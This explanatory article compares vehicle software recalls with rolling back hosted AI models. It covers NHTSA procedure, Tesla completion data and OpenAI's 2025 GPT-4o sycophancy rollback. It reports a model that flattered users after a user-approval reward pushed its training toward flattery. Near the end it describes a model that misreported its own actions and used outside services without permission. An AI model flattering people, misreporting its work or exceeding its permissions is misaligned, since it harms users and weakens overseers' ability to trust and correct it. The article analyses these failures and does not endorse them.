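# Over-the-air vehicle recalls and hosted AI model rollbacks compared

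## What a recall requires and how much control the maker keeps

In a product recall, a maker identifies a safety defect in something it has already sold or released, tells the people affected, remedies the defect free of charge and reports the result. For decades, the hard part was getting the physical product repaired. The maker could write to owners, but a product stayed defective if its owner ignored the letter. Carmakers such as Tesla now repair many safety defects by sending new software to the car, and AI developers can replace a faulty model on their own servers, as OpenAI did with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Does a maker that can change a product from its own servers regain the power to take back what it sold?

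The word "recall" covers much more than retrieving the product. What a recall requires and how much control the maker keeps also depend on who has the copy that needs changing.

### The five tasks of a recall

US vehicle law is a useful example of the whole recall process because Congress and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), have documented it since 1966. According to NHTSA's booklet for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a safety defect is generally a problem that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture. A sticking accelerator counts as a safety defect, but worn brake pads and a broken radio do not.

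Once such a defect exists, someone has to find it, decide to act on it, deliver a remedy, check that the remedy works, and tell users and the authorities.

Manufacturers find defects through their own tests and inspections, while NHTSA looks for them in owners' complaints. No set number of complaints triggers an investigation. The manufacturer usually decides whether to act, and NHTSA reports that most recalls begin before the agency gets involved. If a manufacturer refuses, the agency's investigators can take their evidence to an internal panel, and the agency can send a formal request and eventually order a recall. The manufacturer can challenge that order in federal court, where the agency carries the burden of proof.

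The popular picture of a recall, in which an owner drives to a dealer, comes from how the remedy is delivered. *Title 49—Transportation*, the part of the United States Code that covers vehicle safety, lets the manufacturer of a defective vehicle choose between repairing it, replacing it and refunding its price less depreciation. The manufacturer must do this without charge "when the vehicle or equipment is presented for remedy". That wording descends from a 1974 amendment, which was evidently written with a trip to the dealer in mind. The law does not require private owners to bring their vehicles in, but a rental company may not rent out a recalled car until someone has remedied the defect or, where the recall notice allows it, made a temporary change that removes the danger.

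NHTSA publishes recall completion rates every year, showing the share of recalled vehicles that the manufacturer has recorded as remedied. To check whether a remedy actually removes the defect, the agency can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the recall's remedy or scope was adequate. It tries to finish these investigations within eight months. Owners can come forward late because a recall never expires, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

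The manufacturer must report the defect to NHTSA and inform its dealers. It must also notify owners, usually by first-class mail, within what *Title 49—Transportation* calls "a reasonable time".

A recall does not require the car to go anywhere, and the repair can be finished before the recall formally begins. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had put a software fix on every affected car by November 17, 2025. On December 2, its safety board decided to conduct a recall, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the filing in which Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, about the defect.

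Some Tesla owners find it absurd to call a wireless software fix a recall. Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla shareholder, petitioned NHTSA to stop using the word for such fixes and to end paper notices. According to Teslarati's *This petition urges the NHTSA to stop calling OTA updates ‘recalls’*, the agency replied that a recall notification acknowledges a safety defect "regardless of the manner of the repair", and that owners need to know about a wireless remedy in case the download goes wrong or the defect persists. Merritt has a fair point about the paper notices. In one Tesla recall of 2.2 million vehicles, over a font that was too small, the letters went out about two months later. The agency has the better argument about the word, because however quickly the software is sent, someone still has to find out whether it arrived and whether it worked.

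### How a developer serves and changes a hosted model

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its developer's servers or a cloud company's. People use it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another.

The model itself consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, but users of a hosted model never receive a copy. Their text goes to a data center, where a request router sends it to machines that hold the weights. In an app, the developer typically puts a system prompt before the user's text, with standing instructions on matters such as tone or which requests to decline. The model then computes probabilities for the next piece of text, sampling logic uses them to pick one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Separate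 programs called safety classifiers may screen the input or output, and the user receives only the answer.

The developer can therefore rewrite the system prompt without retraining the model, tighten a classifier, or send requests to a different set of weights. In the last case, the next person to type a question gets a different model without installing anything.

These interventions differ in reach. Businesses that call a model through the API generally write their own system prompts, so changing the prompt in the developer's app doesn't affect them. Many also use a pinned version, a fixed model version that their software keeps calling when the default changes, because a program tuned to one version may not work properly with the next. OpenAI offers such "snapshots" to keep performance and behavior consistent, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, its documentation page for one of its current models.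 The company also offers an unpinned name, "chat-latest", which points to the newest model available in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates to "chat-latest" on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a stricter policy. Each current model name refers to one fixed set of weights, and Anthropic releases changed weights under a new name, according to its *Model IDs and versioning*. A customer who has pinned a defective version will therefore keep using the defective weights after Anthropic releases better ones. Anthropic can still change the router, classifiers and sampling logic around the weights, so it could block some of the harm with a new classifier.

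A maker can replace a bad version with an earlier one, which is a rollback, or with a new, corrected one, which is a forward fix. A rollback can be quick because nobody has to write or train anything, but it requires an older version that still exists and doesn't have the defect. Users also lose whatever the newer version did better. A forward fix avoids that loss, but the maker has to diagnose the defect, build a correction and test it, and the new version can introduce other defects. OpenAI made a small forward fix in September 2026, when it corrected an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three days after releasing them and advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations.

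### Four degrees of control

How much of a recall a maker can carry out depends on who holds the copy, who can refuse the change, and whether the old version still exists. Four arrangements cover most cases.

Tesla changes the software in cars its customers own by over-the-air update, which arrives wirelessly and installs without a workshop visit. According to *Software Updates*, a chapter of the Model S owner's manual, the car downloads the software by itself, normally over the owner's Wi-Fi. The owner can then install it at once, schedule a time or keep rescheduling. The car has to stay in Park during installation, which takes about half an hour for some updates, and driving at the scheduled time cancels it. Owners can also turn on automatic installation, which runs at 2 a.m. if the car is parked at home with more than 10% charge.

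The owner can refuse an update, at least for a while, but Tesla pressures owners to install it. The update screen stays until the owner installs, the warranty excludes harm that results from not installing, and some features may stop working. Tesla may also update the car when it comes in for service. Once the update is installed, the owner can't undo it, because "reverting to a previous software version is not possible". Tesla could presumably repackage old code as a new release, but it normally fixes problems with new code.

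A company that makes driving software and runs it only in robotaxis it owns holds every copy of that software. In a summer 2026 recall of 3,871 driving systems, Waymo used its own records of the software on each vehicle to identify which ones needed the remedy. It began updating on June 16, and by June 29 every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists no owners or dealers to notify, because Waymo owned all the affected vehicles. Passengers have no say in whether a vehicle is updated, and Waymo would hold any surviving copy of the old release.

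Because Waymo owns its cars, it could also restrict freeway driving before it had a remedy to install. An ordinary carmaker can only ask its customers to limit their freeway driving. Even though Waymo controlled every copy of the software, the update took about two weeks. Nobody could refuse it, so that time reflects how the company runs a release.

**A model that its developer hosts.** Anthropic holds the weights of Claude, and people who use the app cannot decline a change of model. API customers can keep a pinned version until Anthropic retires it, after which requests to that version fail. The company gives at least 60 days' notice. It told customers on June 5, 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1, and did so on August 5. Anthropic's control is incomplete because, according to its *Model deprecations*, Amazon Bedrock and one of the Google cloud services that offer Claude set their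 own retirement dates. A version can therefore disappear from one company's servers and stay available on another's.

Hosting also allows narrower measures than replacing the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for handling dangerous behavior in released models, lists what a developer that controls access can do: block particular users, limit how often anyone may call the model, filter outputs or remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The developer can also keep the old version. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons, which included research access and the possible welfare of the models, had little to do with recalls, but the promise also keeps the weights available for a rollback.

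**A model whose weights anyone can download.** An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with the older Llama 2. Everyone who downloads it has a full copy, can ignore any later correction, and can keep the original indefinitely. The developer can still publish better weights as a forward fix for those who want it. O'Brien and colleagues excluded such models from their plan because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reached much the same view in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They describe release as "one-directional" and write that the developer can no longer observe use and that updates work only if others voluntarily adopt them. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a company that itself releases open models and has no obvious motive to exaggerate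 the loss of control.

AI developers do not always keep more control over their products than carmakers do. Waymo's position resembles Anthropic's more than Tesla's. The developer of a downloadable model has less control over its product than a carmaker has over a car with no wireless connection, since the carmaker can at least get the owners' names from state motor vehicle offices. As the table shows, the four arrangements differ most in delivery, while the decision to act stays largely with the maker in every column but the last.

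| Task | Customer's car (Tesla) | Operator's robotaxi (Waymo) | Hosted model (Claude) | Downloaded weights (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the defect | Maker's tests, owners' complaints, NHTSA | Operator's own fleet records, NHTSA | Developer can monitor use, though it sees little of what customers build | Developer cannot see use and relies on outside reports |
| Decide to act | Maker, or NHTSA by order | Operator, or NHTSA by order | Developer; some cloud companies set their own retirement dates | Each holder, for their own copy |
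| Deliver the remedy | Maker sends it, owner installs it | Operator installs it | Developer changes its servers; customers with pinned versions move later | Each holder downloads it or does not |
| Check that it works | Maker reports completion; NHTSA can investigate | Operator knows the software on each car; NHTSA can investigate | Developer can test and monitor the new version | Developer can test the new weights but cannot count the old copies |
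| Tell users and authorities | Report to NHTSA, letters to owners | Report to NHTSA, no outside owners to notify | Developer can email its customers | Public announcement, with no list of holders |

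## Repairing vehicles over the air, step by step

In an over-the-air remedy, the maker repairs the car by sending it a file instead of having a dealer's mechanic do the work. The maker has to build the file, give each car a way to check that it is genuine, and get it installed while nobody is driving. The maker then has to find out which cars have installed it.

### Building and releasing the update

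A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), which run the brakes, windows, cameras and other parts. To fix a software defect, engineers correct the code and turn it into an image, the complete file that an ECU runs. They test the image on lab equipment and in company cars. A single remedy may need new images for several ECUs, which then have to work together.

The maker signs the finished image with a secret key. The car holds a matching public key, which it uses to check that the file came from the maker and that nobody has altered it since. Without that check, an attacker who got between the server and the car could install their own braking software.

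Uptane, an open design for securing vehicle updates, uses one server to store software images and another, the Director, to decide which image each electronic control unit (ECU) should install. Each ECU sends back a signed report of the version it is running. The maker can have ECUs sign with secret keys shared with a server, which makes routine checks faster, but a break-in at that server could force the maker to replace the keys in every vehicle. If each ECU has its own key pair instead, the Director needs only the public key, which a thief could not use to forge a report. These reports let the maker count repaired cars without waiting for workshop paperwork.

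A car that follows the Uptane design also refuses old software by default. It rejects any update whose accompanying data has a lower version number than the data it last received, and any image with a lower release counter than the previous image. Otherwise an attacker could resend a genuine, signed old release that has a known security hole. Uptane lets a maker return to the previous release if the latest one proves less reliable, but the maker needs a special procedure to get past both checks. Releasing a new version with a fix is therefore usually simpler than rolling back.

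A careful carmaker releases software in stages. It starts with company cars, moves to a small share of customers' cars, and widens the release if no faults appear. The carmaker can then stop a bad release partway, so it reaches fewer cars.

### Installing it in the car

A Tesla normally downloads the file over Wi-Fi and installs it only in Park, at a time the owner accepts. Losing the connection during the download does little harm because the old software is still running. Losing power during installation is more serious because an ECU may be left with half of the new program and none of the old one.

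*Error-resilient over-the-air software updates for vehicles* (David, Harbach and colleagues, 2022), a patent that belongs to the truck maker PACCAR, describes a vehicle computer that checks its own storage for a valid backup version before installing anything. If an error occurs during the update, the vehicle can go back to that version.

If an installation fails, the car goes back to the backup copy of its old software. This keeps the car usable but also brings the defect back, so the maker has to try the update again. If the update keeps failing because something in the car has broken, the owner may have to take it to a workshop.

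### What UN Regulation 156 requires

Many countries regulate this process under *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), a United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rule that took effect on January 22, 2021. The European Union applies it but the United States does not, so a company like Tesla has to meet it for the cars it sells in Europe.

Under the regulation, an authority first certifies the maker's software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates, and then approves each type of vehicle. To certify the system, the UK's approval authority assesses it and interviews the people involved, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, so the process differs from a crash test or a brake test.

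For every update, the maker must record:

- its purpose, and the vehicle systems it may affect;
- whether any of those systems needed official approval, and whether the update affects their compliance;
- whether the maker sought approval for the update;
- how and under what conditions a car may install it;
- confirmation that installation will be safe and secure, and that the update passed its tests.

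The questions about approval exist because an authority approves a design before sale, and an update can change the design afterward. The regulation uses a software identification number, the RXSWIN, to link the software in a car to the approvals it depends on. The maker must protect the number against tampering and make it readable from the vehicle, as the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021) explained in a presentation. A maker that doesn't store the number in the car must instead declare the software versions to the authority and renew the declaration whenever the versions change.

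Before installing an over-the-air update, the maker must also tell the user what the update is for, what it changes, how long it should take and which functions will be unavailable meanwhile. If driving during the update could be unsafe, the maker must prevent it. The car may start installing only if it has enough power. It must be able to restore the previous version after a failed update, according to Zastrow (2021), who presented the rule for the carmaker Stellantis. Afterward, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded.

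The EU has applied the regulation since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers send updates that affect approved characteristics, and since July 2024 to new types generally. In July 2026, it began applying the regulation to newly built vehicles of older types whose makers send such updates. Amendments became binding on June 4, 2026, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) lists a proposal to align the official guidance with them.

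These are sensible rules for making an update safe to install, but they set no deadline for installing it and no minimum share of cars that must receive it. A manufacturer could follow the regulation and still have a tenth of its cars on the road with the defect.

### The rearview camera recall of 2026

Tesla's quickest recent recall began on April 10, 2026, when its firmware engineers learned that one of the company's engineering vehicles, running software version 2026.8.6, was slow to show the rearview image after powering up. In affected cars, the camera's picture could take up to 11 seconds to reach the computer behind the touchscreen, and a driver who shifted into reverse during that time saw a blank display. Federal rules require the image to appear promptly, so Tesla reported a "noncompliance" with a safety standard. US law requires manufacturers to remedy a noncompliance, just as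 it requires them to remedy a defect.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), which Tesla filed, gives the chronology. Tesla stopped sending out version 2026.8.6 on April 10, the day it heard of the problem. On April 11 it began sending customers a forward fix, version 2026.8.6.1, which changed the order in which the car's systems start, while it was still working out what the faulty version did in customers' cars. Its engineers collected and analyzed data from April 13 to April 24. Tesla decided on a recall on April 27 and filed the report on May 4.

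The recall covered 218,868 US vehicles. By the filing date, more than 99.92% of them had installed the remedy, leaving at most 175 without it.

Notifying owners took much longer than repairing the cars. Tesla planned to notify its stores and service centers around May 7 and to mail letters to owners on July 3, 83 days after the first cars received the fix. In the letter, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla asks owners to check their software version and to disregard the notice if it is 2026.8.6.1 or later. It tells owners with an earlier version to tap a yellow clock icon on the touchscreen and accept the pending update, which takes less than five minutes. The letter described a problem that had already been fixed for well over 200,000 households, but it was still useful to the owners of the last 175 cars, who might not otherwise have known they had an update to install.

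Tesla could also identify exactly which cars to recall. It estimated that 100% of them had the defect, since they had all run the same faulty code, and its list includes a single Model 3 from the 2017 model year. With a mechanical defect, a manufacturer often has to recall every car that might contain a bad part and then inspect each one.

This speed may not be typical. Tesla found the fault itself and had a correction ready within about a day, which won't be possible with a harder bug. The cars were also unusually easy to reach. The recall covered only cars that had run version 2026.8.6, so their owners had almost certainly connected them and installed an update recently. A recall of older software would include cars that have sat in a garage without a connection for a year. The one-day turnaround also doesn't show how long customers drove with the defect, because the chronology doesn't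 give the date when version 2026.8.6 first reached them. Tesla knew of 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might be related, and of no crashes or injuries.

### Two larger recalls, quarter by quarter

Manufacturers report to NHTSA every quarter how many recalled vehicles they have remedied, so the counts show how a remedy spreads through a fleet. Two of Tesla's largest software recalls now have eight quarterly counts each.

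The first recall concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, whose controls did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla filed it on December 12, 2023, after a years-long investigation, and it covered all models with any version of Autopilot, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The second, from July 2024, concerned cars that might not detect an unlatched hood, which could then fly open. InsideEVs reported that Tesla had already sent the software fix to the affected cars when news of the recall came out.

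For comparison, the table below also includes a Tesla recall that needed a mechanic. Tesla recalled all Model 3s from 2017 to 2020 because opening and closing the trunk could damage the rearview camera's cable. Tesla's service staff had to inspect each car, install a protective guide and replace the cable harness where necessary, according to an NHTSA recall summary.

The percentages come from the counts in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) for Autopilot, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) for the hood and *Recall Annual Report 21V00D* (2026) for the camera cable. The number of cars without the remedy is in parentheses.

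| Quarterly count | Autopilot, software (2,031,220 cars) | Hood, software (1,849,638 cars) | Camera cable, workshop (356,309 cars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 89.7% (209,254) | 89.9% (187,450) | 2.5% (347,325) |
| 2nd | 94.4% (113,627) | 97.7% (41,685) | 6.8% (332,041) |
| 3rd | 97.6% (48,789) | 98.3% (31,056) | 18.1% (291,675) |
| 4th | 98.1% (37,703) | 98.7% (24,196) | 29.1% (252,491) |
| 5th | 98.4% (32,371) | 98.9% (20,018) | 39.0% (217,520) |
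| 6th | 98.6% (28,633) | 99.0% (17,593) | 51.0% (174,515) |
| 7th | 98.7% (25,586) | 99.2% (14,622) | 59.0% (145,969) |
| 8th | 98.8% (23,728) | 99.3% (13,006) | 66.0% (121,145) |

The Autopilot counts of remedied cars run from 1,821,966 in the first quarter of 2024 to 2,007,492 at the end of 2025. The hood counts run from 1,662,188 in the third quarter of 2024 to 1,836,632 in the second quarter of 2026. The cable counts begin in the second quarter of 2022.

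Both software recalls had reached about nine cars in ten by the first count, but progress then slowed. In the second and third quarters of 2024, Tesla cut the number of cars still waiting for the Autopilot remedy by about half each quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, it remedied only 1,858 more, about 7% of those still waiting. An older Tesla recall, over power windows that could pinch a passenger, has progressed even more slowly. Of the 1,096,762 cars it covered, Tesla remedied 1,077 in all of 2025, leaving 6,479, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V702* (2026).

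Software repairs mainly shortened the wait, and the completion rate at the end of two years doesn't show most of that benefit. If each quarterly count held for the following three months, the average car in the Autopilot recall spent about 23 days without the remedy during the two years after the first count. The average was about 17 days for the hood recall and almost 16 months for the camera cable recall. These figures are rough and leave out the weeks before the first count, but the difference is too large to depend on the rounding.

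Some software recalls go less well. Tesla recalled 125,233 cars in 2024 over a faulty seat belt warning, and by March 2026, almost two years later, it had remedied 111,911 of them, or 89.4%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V376* (2026). The Autopilot recall had reached about the same rate by its first count.

### What "remedied" includes and who is left

In these reports, a remedied vehicle is one that the maker has repaired, has inspected and found not to need the repair, or has taken back into its inventory. Inspection matters in the cable recall because some harnesses were undamaged. In a software recall, nearly all the remedied cars should be ones that reported the corrected version or a later one. The figure therefore measures installations, not whether the new software removes the danger. NHTSA later investigated that question in the Autopilot case.

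The 23,728 cars that still lack the Autopilot remedy probably include some that have been scrapped, stolen or exported. The reports have a column for such cars and another for cars whose owners the maker's letters could not reach, but Tesla entered zero in both columns every quarter, for both the Autopilot and hood recalls. That can't be literally true of two million cars over two years, because people crash cars and sell them abroad.

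Toyota does fill in the columns. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 26V038* (2026) covers a 2026 recall of 161,268 Toyota vehicles, also over a rearview camera. By the end of June, Toyota had remedied 75,476 of them and listed 5,554 as unreachable and 1,530 as scrapped, stolen or exported. That last group is just under 1% of the recall. The same share of Tesla's Autopilot recall would be about 19,000 cars, most of the remainder. The fleets differ in age, so this is only an indication of scale, but it suggests that many of the missing cars are no longer on US roads.

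The rest presumably include cars in storage, cars with a broken or missing connection, and cars whose owners keep postponing the update. The danger ranges widely, from a wreck in a scrapyard, which needs no remedy, to a car driven every day but never connected to Wi-Fi, which needs one badly. Tesla's counts don't separate cars in use from those that aren't, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the completion rate among cars in use is 99% or 99.9%.

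### Why the average makes software look better than it is

In its annual report on recalls, NHTSA (2026) put the average completion rate for vehicle recalls begun in 2024 at 73.4%. That was the highest rate since at least 2014, and the lowest was 61.5%, in 2021. The Autopilot and hood recalls reached 98.8% and 99.3%, about 25 percentage points above the 2024 average, but much of that difference comes from which cars are in the comparison.

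Vehicle age accounts for a large part of the difference. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a study that Congress ordered, identifies age as the main reason for low completion. Owners of cars up to three years old still go to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, and the completion rate for these cars has historically been about 87%, compared with a weighted average of 65.8% for all vehicle recalls from 2012 to 2022. Tesla sold most of its US cars recently, whereas the 73.4% figure covers vehicles of every age and type, including heavy trucks and school buses.

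The second advantage is that Tesla is a single brand with a connection to its own cars. Other makers have to find the owner, usually by letter, and one of them found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be getting their notices. In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles change owner or address in a year. Tesla sends a software update to the car itself, so a change of owner doesn't matter.

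A software repair also needs no parts. NHTSA's annual report shows that makers had a final remedy available within 60 days of filing in 79% of the vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025. But those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles, so the large recalls tended to wait longer. At the eleven makers with the longest delays, a late remedy took between 126 and 299 days on average. Unlike the age of the cars, not needing parts is an advantage of the method itself. It applies only to defects that software can fix, which excludes physical faults such as a frayed cable.

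The average includes software recalls, so it doesn't measure workshop repairs alone either. Nearly a quarter of the vehicles recalled in 2024 were in recalls that makers remedied at least partly over the air, and recalls that end near 99% completion raise the average.

Tesla's camera cable recall is a fairer comparison, because the maker is the same and the cars were fairly new. By early 2026, almost four years after the first letters went out, Tesla had remedied 305,941 of the 356,309 cars, or 85.9%, close to NHTSA's 87% for young cars. Compared with either figure, over-the-air delivery raises the final completion rate by perhaps 12 or 13 percentage points, about half the gain that the 73.4% average suggests. The gain in speed remains large, since completion in the first quarterly count was 90% with over-the-air delivery and 2.5% without it.

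### How many vehicles this affects

NHTSA's annual report also charts the recalls that manufacturers fixed wholly or partly over the air. The third column below compares those totals with all vehicles recalled in the same year.

| Year | Vehicles in over-the-air recalls | Share of all recalled vehicles | Maker with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,964,505 | 6.8% | Mercedes-Benz, 1,636,688 |
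| 2022 | 5,226,126 | 16.8% | Tesla, 3,738,144 |
| 2023 | 2,681,425 | 7.7% | Tesla, 2,569,151 |
| 2024 | 6,789,628 | 23.1% | Tesla, 5,098,363 |
| 2025 | 4,404,887 | 15.1% | Ford, 2,365,332 |

The totals vary widely from year to year because a few huge recalls dominate them. The Autopilot recall alone made up three quarters of the 2023 figure. Tesla's share of the vehicles has changed more steadily, falling from 96% in 2023 to 75% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, when Ford, Volvo, General Motors, BMW and others also sent out remedies over the air.

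The title of NHTSA's chart overstates the repairs by calling the recalled vehicles "remedied" over the air. The chart's figure for Tesla, 5,098,363, is exactly the sum of the full populations of its eight such recalls in 2024, as listed by NHTSA and by autosofttoday, a website that tracks software recalls. It includes all 125,233 cars in the seat belt recall, although more than 13,000 of them still had no remedy in March 2026. It also counts a car again each time a new recall covers it. Tesla's largest recall of 2024 covered 2.2 million cars, so a good part of the 5.1 million must be the same cars, recalled two or three times that year.

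## Rolling back a hosted AI model, step by step

The developer of a hosted model doesn't have to update each customer's copy, as a carmaker must update each car. It can edit the model's instructions, filter its answers, switch off a feature, restore the old weights or train new ones. These measures are listed roughly from fastest to slowest, and developers often use several in turn.

### From a prompt edit to retraining

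The quickest measure is to edit the system prompt, because an employee can change a line and the next conversation will use the new wording. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could see it because xAI lets users view Grok's prompts. An xAI engineer quoted by Fortune (2025) said the company removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out.

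That case was easy because the defect was a sentence in the prompt, and deleting the sentence removed it. If the defect is in the weights, a new instruction can counter it but not remove it. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it would sometimes search for Musk's posts and follow them. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that xAI dealt with this by changing the system prompt in July 2025. Whatever the model had learned in training that caused this behavior was presumably still there.

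A prompt edit can also have unintended effects. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so the company told Claude Code, its programming agent, to keep the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Engineers tested the instruction for several weeks and saw no harm. After releasing it on April 16, 2026, they ran broader evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, and found that the instruction had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. They removed it on April 20.

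The developer can also change the filters, or safety classifiers, around the model. Tightening an existing filter means lowering the score at which it blocks a request or an answer, which takes little longer than editing a prompt. Building a new one takes more time because someone has to collect examples of the bad answers and train a program to recognize them. Filters work well against output that is easy to recognize, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, but poorly against flattery, where each sentence may be harmless and the problem is the pattern. Filters also block some good answers by mistake. If a service gives a billion answers a day, a filter that wrongly blocks one harmless answer in a thousand would block about a million of them a day.

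Switching off a feature stops the harm it does, even if nobody yet knows the cause. The developer can turn off web search, for example, or a bot's ability to post in public, and leave everything else running. If engineers have already built the switch, this can be faster than adding a filter. But people who used the feature properly lose it too, and the same defect may appear in the parts still running.

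Sending traffic back to the old weights removes everything the latest training added, including defects that nobody has diagnosed. This is the main advantage of a rollback over a prompt edit, which can only address problems someone has thought of. However, restoring the old weights doesn't help if the fault is in the software that runs them.

Retraining is the slowest of the five measures and the only one that can change a behavior present in every existing version. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in mental distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, so 20% to 35% of them remained.

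### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI explained the problem first in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then at greater length on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

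The defect came from training. To update a model, OpenAI takes a base model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each signal measures something different, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users. The developer decides how much each signal counts toward the total score, which determines the highest-scoring answer when different signals favor different answers.

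Suppose a frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.66 to 0.50. If it counts for only 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.58, and training pushes the model toward flattery even though neither signal has changed. These numbers are made up, but the April update seems to have gone wrong in much the same way.

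The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means that something is wrong with an answer. Other changes involved fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT use a person's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general.

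The shorter post gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records that a user enjoyed being told they were right, but doesn't capture any harm this does them over the next month.

### Why the tests didn't stop it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI had tested it on the company's standard question sets, including those that tested its behavior, and it generally did well. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

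The doubts came from expert testers, employees who spend a lot of time talking to each new model before launch. Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, and nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the model's test scores were good, a decision it later called wrong. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, software developer Willison (2025) wrote that the company's biggest mistake was trusting the test scores over these testers.

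OpenAI's decision to release the model despite testers' doubts is partly defensible, since a company that held back every version a tester found slightly odd would release very little. It is harder to excuse that no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

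The A/B test was a poor substitute because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just used as a reward. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up will probably earn more of them in the test, even if it has become worse in other ways.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25. It didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, they saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which OpenAI said quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, they began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

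OpenAI restored the old version for free users first. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on Tuesday that their rollback was complete, paid subscribers were still waiting, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the withdrawn version was heavily used even in a few days.

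The prompt edit was fast but left the faulty weights running. The rollback took them out of service, so OpenAI didn't need to know first which of the combined changes was to blame. It was still investigating that on May 2, three days after the old version returned. The rollback also didn't show that the old version was free of flattery, and the company planned further changes to its training methods and system prompts.

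OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests, announce even subtle updates, and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when the A/B test results looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they hadn't directly blocked launches.

The company appears to have kept the promise about blocking launches. In September 2026, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026) reports that the model was less prone to laziness but had got worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before acting. It sometimes used outside services without permission when that might be unsafe.

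### Why replacing a model takes hours

In principle, a rollback only requires the request router to send people's messages to the old weights. That works immediately if enough machines still run the old weights to serve everybody. Usually too few do, because the machines that ran the old version now run the new one.

The developer therefore has to switch its machines back to the old weights. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split it across tens of chips, as *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains for Anthropic's models. To switch one such group of chips, the developer stops sending it new requests, lets it finish the answers in progress, loads the old weights, tries some test prompts and starts sending it requests again. The group can't serve users during the switch. If a developer can spare 5% of its machines at a time and each batch takes an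 hour, switching all of them takes 20 hours. Larger batches would be faster, but the remaining machines might not be able to handle the traffic.

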